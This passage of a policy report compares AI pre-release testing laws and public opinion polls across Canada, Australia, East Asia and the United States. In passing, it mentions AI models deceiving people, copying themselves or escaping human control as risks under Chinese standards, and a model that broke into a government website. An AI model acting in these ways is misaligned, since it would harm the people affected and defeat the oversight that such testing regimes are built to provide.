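Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) reached Parliament in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" AI, and the first draft left the government to define that term later. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed high-impact uses such as hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose systems. Before releasing a system, a developer would have had to assess what harm it could do and test whether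 its safeguards worked.

AIDA would have let developers run the required tests themselves. The minister could have ordered an independent audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the law, and could have halted a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. But the same minister was also responsible for promoting the industry.

The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, ended the parliamentary session and every unfinished government bill lapsed. His successor, Mark Carney, could have reintroduced it but did not. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less emphasis on regulation, at a time when many governments were shifting their focus from AI safety to AI adoption.

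The Trudeau government founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million in funding over five years. The institute researches AI risks and works with similar institutes abroad, but it cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

The Canadian government returned to legislation on 10 June 2026 with Bill C-34, which would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, quotes two specialists who welcomed the bill with reservations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada said its effectiveness would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted stronger action on chatbots that flatter their users. This duty could come to include testing before release, but a company might also meet it with age checks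 and warnings.

Solomon has since sounded firmer. In September, he confirmed plans for a powerful technology regulator (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, 2026). The same month, he was talking to other G7 countries about an international organisation for AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November, Jäger's *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (2026) reported his view that Canadians' safety was the "number one priority". He had not announced a duty to submit frontier models for testing.

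### How the two countries compare

| Plan | Duty to test | Outside check | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's guardrails, 2024 | Yes, before release | For some systems, depending on the final rules | Dropped in 2025 |
| Canada's AIDA, with the 2023 amendments | Yes, before release | Only if the minister ordered an audit | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia's frontier standards, November 2026 | Companies must allow evaluation, with no timing announced | Yes | Announced, with legislation to follow |
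| Canada's Bill C-34, June 2026 | Depends on how regulators define acting responsibly | Not settled | Introduced in Parliament |

Both shelved plans would have covered more kinds of AI than Australia's new 2026 standards, because they included uses such as hiring and health care. The new standards, however, do more to ensure that someone other than the developer examines models such as OpenAI's.

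Australian ministers have responded to public opinion more openly than Solomon has in his reported remarks. Husic used it to justify the guardrails, and Charlton acknowledged it while defending the decision not to create a regulator. In November, Albanese said that "social licence", meaning public acceptance of an industry, was "absolutely critical". Three ministers in the same government were able to appeal to much the same public mood in support of different policies, partly because wanting AI to be safe is compatible with all of them.

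Public support probably made Australia's change of policy easier, but it is unlikely to have caused it. About nine in ten Australians wanted a national regulator in early 2024, but the government dropped the guardrails the following year and was still relying on softer standards in July 2026. It announced a regulator only after a company had taken three months to report that its model had broken into a government website.

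## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China: public opinion and testing rules

China requires companies to test chatbots before releasing them to the public. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess the risks themselves, while testing is voluntary in Japan and Singapore. There is less polling on testing in these four countries than in Britain or Australia. The 2023 nine-country survey, which left out China, seems to be the only published poll that asked the general public in any of them whether outsiders should test AI before release. Most of the evidence on public opinion comes from questions about regulation and trust.

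### Japanese opinion

Kyodo News polled people across Japan by telephone in April 2023, and 69.4% called for stricter regulation of AI development (The Japan Times, 2023). In a postal survey by the Yomiuri newspaper a year later, 89% thought the law should deal with misinformation made by AI (The Yomiuri Shimbun, *89% seek regulation of AI-generated misinformation in Japan*, 2024).

Neither poll used an online panel, so both could reach people who rarely go online. They suggest that indifference to rules was not the reason Japan came last in the 2023 survey, with 59% agreeing that experts should test powerful AI. But neither poll asked about testing. Testing would also do little about misinformation, because a model that passes every safety test can still write a convincing lie about a candidate.

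In the more recent University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, from the winter of 2024–25, most Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and a third or less thought the existing rules were adequate. The survey also asked whether assurances such as human override or an independent third-party check would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Japan's score was the lowest of the 47 countries, but still 69%.

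Low trust may help to explain these answers. At least half of the Japanese respondents had little confidence that their government would use AI in the public interest. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* lists low trust in authorities as one of three likely causes of Japanese pessimism about AI, along with a bleak economic outlook and low use of the technology. People who distrust institutions in general might want stricter rules but still not find a certificate very reassuring.

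No Japanese poll from 2026 on testing or an AI regulator appears to be available in English.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, a few months after the Melbourne survey, so the survey's low score for existing rules does not reflect opinion of the act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes the act as a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and national policy without detailed rules for companies. The act's preparatory study group had recommended promoting safety assessments and certification, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. The act requires neither and carries no monetary penalties.

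If a developer released a powerful model in Japan without testing it, officials could use the act to ask the company for information, advise it to do better and tell the public if it ignored them, as Nemko Digital explains. They could not fine the company under the act. Laws on personal data or product safety might apply, but only if the company had broken one of them.

Publicity and government contracts give companies some reason to cooperate. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, a guide for overseas businesses, warns that a company could lose business and reputation if it can't explain how it keeps its AI secure.

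Japan's AI Safety Institute says it supports the government by investigating AI safety, studying evaluation methods and creating standards, and that it serves as a hub for the work of companies and universities (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) covers its evaluation guides, its work on international standards and its cooperation with other countries. The institute therefore seems to spend more of its time on how to test AI than on testing particular frontier models, which is the main activity of Britain's AISI. Companies don't have to follow the Japanese guides.

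### South Korea's law on the largest models

South Korean polling on AI rules is hard to find in English, and none of it appears to cover compulsory testing. In the 2024 survey of 11 countries, support for an independent authority was lowest in South Korea and Italy, at around 60%. The South Korean government has nonetheless gone further than most governments on AI rules.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields such as health care and for "high-performance" systems. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall into both groups. The high-performance duties are the ones that matter for frontier models. The draft rules use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and further risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package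 of Regulations*. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would finalise its decree largely as drafted.

The South Korean threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would pass the EU's threshold but not South Korea's. With the same amount of text, a developer would reach the South Korean threshold at about 830 billion parameters:

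10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹¹

A developer above the threshold has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, manage incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The developer does this work itself. The act also provides for an AI Safety Research Institute with a role in evaluation, but a developer doesn't need the institute's approval to launch. The act is closer to the EU's rules than to licensing, but it sets a higher threshold and puts less emphasis on outside evaluators.

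The ministry has some powers that AISI lacks. According to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), refusing a government inspection or ignoring a corrective order can lead to a fine. The act also applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the South Korean market, and some of them must appoint a representative in the country.

### A fine that few developers would notice

South Korea's largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. The EU's maximum for a large developer could be tens of thousands of times as much. The South Korean fine would be less than a frontier developer's legal costs, so an order to fix or suspend a product would worry the company far more.

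Even that fine is mostly on hold, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, which will end in January 2027 at the earliest. The International Trade Administration, the US government's export agency, says officials will generally put off investigations as well as fines, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. That exception suits pre-release testing poorly, because tests are meant to find dangers before they cause harm. If a developer skipped its risk assessment in 2026 and no serious harm resulted, officials probably wouldn't investigate.

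*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the delay's effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also criticises the government for adding "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, which it interprets as a shift from oversight to growth. The criticism of the delay is fair, but the new name is weak evidence of that shift.

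According to Yoo's report, the ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, so companies have been legally bound by them since January, though they face little risk of a penalty for ignoring them. This helps a company's safety team, who can tell their managers that the law requires an assessment, but a manager in a hurry to launch may still ask what happens if they don't do one.

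### Singapore: high trust and voluntary tests

The most detailed local survey comes from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. A polling company sent the questionnaire to panel members in May 2024, and 1,014 of the 1,200 responses were valid. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) reports widespread support for regulating AI, but its summary gives no percentage. Respondents trusted Singapore's government, universities and armed forces to oversee AI, and had low confidence in international organisations, the United States and China.

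*Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore* (Cayabyab and Trajano, 2026) found that people who thought more about ethics in everyday life were more supportive of AI research and of using AI, and even more supportive of regulating it. Support for regulation therefore did not come mainly from people who disliked the technology. People with more education and higher incomes also tended to support both research and regulation. In Britain, too, people on higher incomes were more likely to say that laws would make them comfortable with AI. Age was the strongest demographic predictor in Singapore, where older people used AI less and wanted more regulation.

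*Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (Trajano, Seet and colleagues, 2025) asked people to list ways in which AI might cause harm, but doesn't appear to have asked about testing. Of the 1,016 answers, 46% concerned scams, cybercrime and other threats to security, and only 2.4% concerned weak regulation or ethics. This suggests that testing how much a model helps with fraud would address the fear Singaporeans mention most. The low figure for regulation and ethics isn't evidence that people were content with the rules, because people list harms before remedies.

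Marketing-Interactive reports that 81% of respondents in Singapore supported joint efforts by government and AI companies "to test AI tools for government services". Here "test" means trying out the tools to see if they are useful, so the result doesn't show support for independent testing. A newer local poll, Blackbox's *SensingSG Q2 2026 Special Report* (2026), found worries about jobs and fairness. For example, 72% expected older workers to be left behind.

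Singapore has no general law that requires companies to test AI before release. RVO's *Singapore’s AI Ecosystem* (2026), a report for the Dutch government, calls Singapore's approach "soft law", unlike the EU's hard law, and says Singapore developed its rules with companies, sector by sector. The main tool is AI Verify, a testing framework and software that companies can use to check their own systems. VietnamPlus' *Singapore accelerates in global AI race* reports that in 2025 the government and the AI Verify Foundation ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which organisations tested their AI applications.

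An application is the finished product, such as a hospital's system for summarising patient notes. Testing that system can show whether its summaries leave out allergies, which a general test of the underlying model might miss. Application testing would not normally show whether the model could help someone attack a power station. Singapore's AI safety institute, at Nanyang Technological University, researches model testing and has joined other countries' institutes in trial evaluations, but it has no power to make developers take part.

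High trust in government makes voluntary testing easier to sustain. ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, notes that 58% of Singaporeans were anxious about AI even though 81% trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. Many people may assume that officials would act if something went wrong. A poll could show whether they know that testing is voluntary, and whether they would mind.

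### What Chinese respondents say, and may not say

KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the Chinese results of the Melbourne survey. In China, 63% of respondents said AI regulation was necessary, compared with 70% across all the countries. But 69% thought current safeguards were sufficient, compared with 43% overall. At least 32% must have held both views, which makes sense if they were thinking of the regulation they already had. Almost half (49%) knew of AI rules in their country, the highest share in the survey.

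*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, in which 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreed. In the same survey, 90.8% said an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. This is the closest Chinese result to a measure of support for compulsory testing, but such a framework could be a list of principles with no test in it, and students at top universities are a small and unusual part of the population.

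One way the political setting affects these answers is by making respondents cautious. Telling a pollster that safeguards are inadequate means criticising the government, and respondents can't be sure who will see their answers, so the 69% is probably too high. The effect on the 63% is harder to guess, because "regulation is necessary" could be praise for existing policy or a complaint that there isn't enough of it. Agreeing that the Chinese government should regulate AI was also a very safe answer for the students.

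Lawfare argues against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value, because AI development there "is not unfolding in an open information environment". People who have never read about a chatbot harming someone can honestly say they aren't worried.

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* describes the country's enthusiasm for AI as real but explains it differently. Many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and their optimism and fear can look the same from outside. A clerk who takes evening classes in AI because he fears losing his job would show up in a survey as a keen user.

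Researchers can get around some of the caution with a list experiment. Half the sample sees three harmless statements, and the other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "the government does too little to make AI safe". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit agreeing with the sensitive one. If the two groups averaged 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of people would agree with the sensitive statement. There seems to be no published list experiment on AI testing in China.

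### What China tests before launch

China sets rules that companies must meet before they launch generative AI services for the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* explains that a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company that builds an app on a model another company has already filed can use a simpler procedure.

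The standard behind the assessment took effect in November 2025. It is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. For a company with a new chatbot, the process goes roughly like this:

1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
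2. It compiles at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks.
3. It puts a sample of the questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. It uses two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should not refuse.
5. It sends a report of the assessment to the CAC as part of its filing.

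The first risk on the list is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under "socialist core values" and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14, such as breaches of privacy or copyright. The first two groups therefore make up about three-quarters of the required minimum (850 of 1,130 questions). Not all of these questions are political, since the socialist values section also covers pornography and the promotion of violence.

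Some of the questions that a model should answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

Companies whose models are tested, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to write the standard, along with universities and state bodies. But they do not make the final decision on their own results. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* reports that local CAC officials themselves question models, often about political matters and President Xi Jinping, and that a CAC team visited one company in Hangzhou to audit its model. The account of the visit comes from an anonymous employee, and practice may vary by place. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* also found that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing.

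### Forbidden answers and dangerous abilities

China's system meets several of the demands in Western polls. Testing is mandatory before release, and a public body can check the results and keep the product off the market. But that body is not independent of the government, and the tests mostly cover problems other than catastrophic risks.

An earlier technical document, from 2024, told developers to pay attention to a model's potential to deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons, but did not explain how they should do this. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that the draft national standard dropped this passage, and none of the 31 risks in the final version is such a dangerous ability. Some harmful answers might still fail under a catch-all category for content that other laws prohibit.

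With a 90% pass mark, a model can pass even if 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 contain one of the listed risks. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but one complete and correct set of instructions for a biological weapon would be too many. Someone testing for weapons risks would therefore look for the most dangerous thing the model can do rather than its average performance.

British testers also switch a model's safeguards off. The Chinese assessment counts refusing a forbidden question as a success, so a Chinese company has every reason to make its safeguards as strong as it can beforehand. A model could refuse every forbidden question and still be able to break into a hospital's computers.

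Chinese developers publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. The companies could have tested the rest privately, and the filing rules would have required them to assess many of these models, but those reports go to the CAC instead of the public.

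The filing rules also cover only services in mainland China, so they offer little assurance to people abroad who download a Chinese open-weight model.

This may change. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others, described planned standards that would address the risk of AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable and did not specify whether anyone outside the companies would do the testing.

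### Strict rules without the strongest demand

| Country | Legal duty to test | Who does the testing | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | Companies that choose to | Guides suggest methods |
| South Korea | Risk assessment for models above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | The developer, which reports to the ministry | Safety risks over the model's life |
| Singapore | None | Companies that choose to | Mostly finished applications |
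| China | Yes, for public services that could shape opinion | The company, with checks by officials | Mainly forbidden or harmful content |

Countries with more public support for AI regulation do not always have stricter rules. More than 80% of Britons supported an independent authority in the 2024 survey, about 20 percentage points more than in South Korea, yet of the two, only South Korea has put legal duties on frontier developers. China has the strictest pre-launch rules of the four Asian countries, although the share of Chinese respondents who thought regulation necessary was below the international average.

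Most Chinese respondents thought the safeguards were already sufficient, perhaps because people stop asking for regulation once they have it. That would not explain the answers from India, where Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, lists no compulsory filing before launch. Only 48% of Indians in the Melbourne survey thought AI needed regulation, the lowest share of any country, and a large majority thought existing safeguards were enough. Indians' very high trust in their government to regulate AI probably explains more of their answers than the content of Indian law does.

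Governments also have their own reasons for their AI policies. China was censoring the internet long before chatbots existed, and ChinaTalk calls political censorship the "bottom line" of the standard. Japan's leaders want their country to be the most AI-friendly in the world, regardless of what the Japanese public thinks of the existing rules.

South Korea is the best place to test whether an AI law changes public support for an independent authority. The 2024 survey took place before the AI Basic Act came into force, so a pollster could now ask a similar sample the same question. If support had fallen well below 60%, that would be some evidence that the act had reassured people, provided they had heard of it.

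## How the results compare with the United States

Americans and Europeans answer questions about testing AI in much the same way, but their governments' policies differ more. The EU requires developers to test the most powerful models, while the US federal government, like the British one, relies on companies to volunteer.

### Identical questions

In the 2023 nine-country survey, most Americans supported both expert testing and a government-backed institute. Based on the published ranges, American support for expert testing could be anywhere from equal to British support to 17 points lower.

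Earlier that year, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, worked with several universities and an American think tank to survey 4,000 Americans and 9,350 people in ten European countries. In both the United States and Europe, the share who "totally agree" that AI needs careful management had grown over about five years. Almost any policy counts as careful management, so we can learn little from this about support for testing. AlgoSoc asked a more specific question in 2025, about whether government should decide when AI is safe, and Americans' answers did not differ notably from those of the Dutch and the Danes.

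Surveys that asked the same questions in different countries have found clearer differences in attitudes to AI and trust in government. Americans were more likely than continental Europeans to see AI's effects on society as negative. They were also the least likely of any nationality in Stanford HAI's comparison to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Americans may therefore want AI tested as much as Europeans do, but trust the officials who would enforce a law less.

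### What American pollsters asked about testing

Gallup's 2025 survey is the closest American match to the 2023 question on expert testing. The interviews took place between 25 April and 5 May, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. An organisation with that aim has no obvious reason to exaggerate demand for safety rules.

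Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of respondents thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% thought the government should and 37% thought each company should. Those shares total 157%, so respondents could give more than one answer, and at least 20% must have chosen both experts and the government. The question was about who should do the testing and did not mention a law.

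AIPI did ask about a law in its June 2026 poll, describing a bill that would require companies to run safety tests on the most powerful systems before releasing them. Respondents were given an argument for the bill and an argument that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control over AI development. Support was 71%, with 13% opposed and 16% not sure. The bill would make testing mandatory but not independent, because the companies would do it themselves. AIPI campaigns for AI safety measures, but its question presented the opposing side fairly.

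The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Letting the federal government block a release had 80% support. Verasight asked people whether they supported or opposed each measure, without giving them arguments against it.

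These American results differ by 30 points, although both polls took place in the same month. Verasight found 89% support for outside review. In AIPI's poll, 59% supported government testing for national security risks after reading that critics feared it would slow American AI. Someone could make Americans look either keener on testing than the British or less keen by choosing which American poll to cite.

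### What they asked about a regulator

MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported on 2 October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The figure comes from the regular poll that Harvard's Center for American Political Studies runs with the Harris Poll and HarrisX. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support, because voters can take it to mean that the other party won't control the agency. "Independent" may reassure British respondents in a similar way.

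In February 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults from opt-in panels a more detailed question, about a proposed federal agency that would monitor new AI programs, anticipate problems, define best practices, advise on policy and enforce regulation. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that 80% supported the proposal. The programme does not campaign for policies, but it chose the proposals in this series because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. Although the results are good evidence about those proposals, they are therefore poor evidence that Americans agree about AI policy in general.

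The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a stronger sample, a probability panel of 1,320 adults, between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% thought it had done too much. The share answering "too little" had been 65% in February and March, and the rise is within sampling error.

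### Each American question beside its nearest match

| American result | Nearest result elsewhere | Wording | Does a difference survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts should test powerful AI, 2023: 59–76% | UK, 2023: 76% | Same | Unknown without the exact US figure |
| Independent experts should test AI before release (Vigers and Lall): 72% | UK, experts should test powerful AI, 2023: 76% | Similar | No |
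| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall): 80% | EU, careful regulation even if it constrains developers, 2026: 80% | Similar | There is none |
| Bill making companies test before release (AIPI): 71% | UK, companies should have to test for harms before release, 2026: 78% | Similar | Probably not |
| Federal power to block a risky system (Verasight): 80% | UK, power to halt AI found to cause harm, 2025: 89% | Similar | Possibly |
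| New federal AI agency (Program for Public Consultation): 80% | Independent authority for generative AI, 2024: UK over 80%, Italy around 60% | Similar | Depends on the country chosen |
| Bipartisan agency should regulate AI (MediaPost): 74% | Australia, national body like the medicines regulator, 2024: about 90% | Different | No |
| Independent review before deployment (Verasight): 89% | UK, third-party audit before deployment, 2026: 42% | Different | No |
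| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center): 68% | Australia, too little regulation is the bigger worry, 2025: 74% | Different | No |

Only the 2023 survey used the same wording. In every other pair, something besides nationality could account for the gap.

The British and American questions about compulsory testing by companies are among the most closely matched. Support was 7 points higher in Britain. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, or nearly 5 if weighting widened the British margin by half, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the American respondents had just read an argument against the bill, which could easily have lowered support by 7 points, and there is no sign that the British respondents had read one.

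The 9-point gap on blocking a product is also larger than sampling error. The American question was about letting the government act against a system "found to pose a risk", which describes almost every AI system. Some Americans may have objected to that low threshold, or to giving the federal government this power. The British question was about AI that had already caused harm, and few people would object to stopping such a product.

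The match between the 80% results in Gallup's survey and Eurobarometer is partly luck, because the two asked different questions. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, an answer that people content with the few rules the United States already had could also choose. Gallup gave slower progress as the drawback, whereas Eurobarometer gave constraints on developers. The results still rule out a large American majority for putting speed above everything else, since only 9% in Gallup's survey chose to develop AI as quickly as possible.

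The choice of country and poll to compare with the United States can matter as much as the question wording. In the 2024 survey, support for an AI agency was about the same among Americans as among Britons, and roughly 20 points higher than among Italians. But Americans look much keener on regulation than Britons when that US result is compared with Public First's 2023 poll, in which 62% of Britons backed a government agency.

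The two results on outside audits are the least comparable pair. Verasight's respondents judged outside review on its own merits, while YouGov's may have picked only the remedies they thought most useful. The gap between Verasight's 89% and YouGov's 42% therefore does not show that Americans are twice as keen on audits.

Most Americans surveyed wanted AI safety rules despite competition with China, even though accepting delay could put the country's lead at risk. Vigers and Lall report that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and at least 59% must have held that view and still wanted to keep safety rules. In AIPI's poll, 69% of voters preferred more safety review and 19% preferred a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. All the voters had first read that some leaders wanted those companies to stay ahead of foreign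 competitors.

In 2024, Britons were almost evenly split between prioritising responsible development and staying at the frontier. The British question included a Chinese lead as a possible result of caution and AIPI's did not, so the near-tie does not show that Britons worry more about China than Americans do.

### Party divisions

Americans' answers divide along party lines on some questions about AI but not on others:

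| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% |
| Create a federal AI agency (Program for Public Consultation) | 85% | 79% |
| Require companies to test before release (AIPI) | 72% | 72% |
| Support government safety testing (AIPI) | 56% | 65% |

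The 22-point gap at the top of the table is much too large to be sampling error. It comes from the only question in the table about the government's record, and the administration at the time was Republican. Democrats who think President Trump has done too little about AI may think the same about housing and the climate. Even so, 58% of Republicans agreed that their own party's administration had done too little.

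Republicans appear keener than Democrats on government testing, though the 9-point difference is about the size of the margin of error once weighting is included. A real difference would make sense if people were picturing officials from the current administration. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported a similar pattern in March, when 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. Both figures are well below support for most specific proposals, perhaps because people associate the word "regulation" with paperwork but see a safety test as something they would want.

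Two campaign groups have asked Republicans whether testing should be compulsory. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported in May on a poll of Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. In that poll, 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing before release. A month later, AIPI found that Republicans favoured required government review by 62% to 24%, with 14% not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, support was 72%, close to the 71% in the first poll.

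In Britain, people on the left and right were only 6 points apart on whether laws would make them more comfortable with AI. American gaps on specific safety proposals are about the same size, although they are measured by party identity and the British gap by a scale of political values. British views on AI can still be partisan. Reform UK voters were much less keen than Labour voters on taxing work done by AI.

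### Voluntary testing in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, is a Commerce Department office that tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI review models before release, according to Techyes' *Trump AI executive order* (2026). CAISI exists only through executive action, so a president could close it without Congress's approval. In AIPI's poll, 64% of respondents wanted to establish it in law, including 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans.

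On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers of the most advanced models to share them with the government up to 30 days before release. He had postponed an earlier version because he worried it could make it harder to compete with China. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some of those involved had pushed for a mandatory scheme. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured a voluntary one with a shorter testing window than others had wanted.

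Testing under the order is voluntary, and officials can't make it compulsory by reinterpreting the order. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the testing section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Officials finalised the detailed testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. Outsiders can't check whether a company has followed the framework until officials publish it. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's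 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The Decoder reports that one of those companies, OpenAI, called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, and for independent audits, in a strategy paper published when Trump signed the June order. British ministers fear that a testing duty would drive developers away. OpenAI's position weakens that argument only a little, because a company might welcome one test by its own government and still refuse to take another in each country where it sells. Many Americans would also be suspicious of OpenAI's proposal. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

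### State laws and the drafts in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. But a developer that skipped a test promised in its plan would break the law, and California could fine it up to $1 million.

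New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take a similar approach from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Neither state requires officials to test a model before the public can use it.

Congress could replace these laws with stronger or weaker ones. A House draft bill of 4 June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll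 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Like the other draft, it would override state laws. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

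Voters may accept that exchange more readily than state politicians. In AIPI's poll, 50% wanted states to be able to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules without that limit, and 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all. Someone in the first group could support either draft, provided it contained real federal rules. The question didn't specify how strong those rules would have to be, which is what the two sides in Congress are arguing about.

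### Do Europeans want strict rules more than Americans do?

Americans and Europeans gave similar answers on the best-matched questions, and the remaining gaps are small enough that differences in wording could explain them. The polls therefore give little support to the common explanation that European and American AI laws differ because Europeans want strict rules and Americans don't. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. The poll covered registered voters of every party, not just Fox's largely conservative audience.

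Americans have backed a stricter rule than the EU has adopted for AI that makes critical decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. In the University of Maryland survey, 78% wanted such AI to pass a government-designed test before use. The EU's AI Act will let the makers of most such systems assess their own products, and it won't require even that until December 2027. Europeans might support a government-designed test just as widely, but Eurobarometer's headline results don't include a comparable question.

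Europe and the United States differ more in their laws than in public opinion. A developer that refuses to test a powerful model can face a large fine in the EU, whereas the US federal government can only ask it to test. Britain is an exception in Europe because its frontier testing is voluntary, like CAISI's in the United States, although the British public supports compulsory testing at least as strongly as the American public does.

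The legal difference may not last either. If Congress passed the Senate draft as Stan describes it, American officials could block an unsafe model before its release, whereas the EU could restrict it only afterwards.
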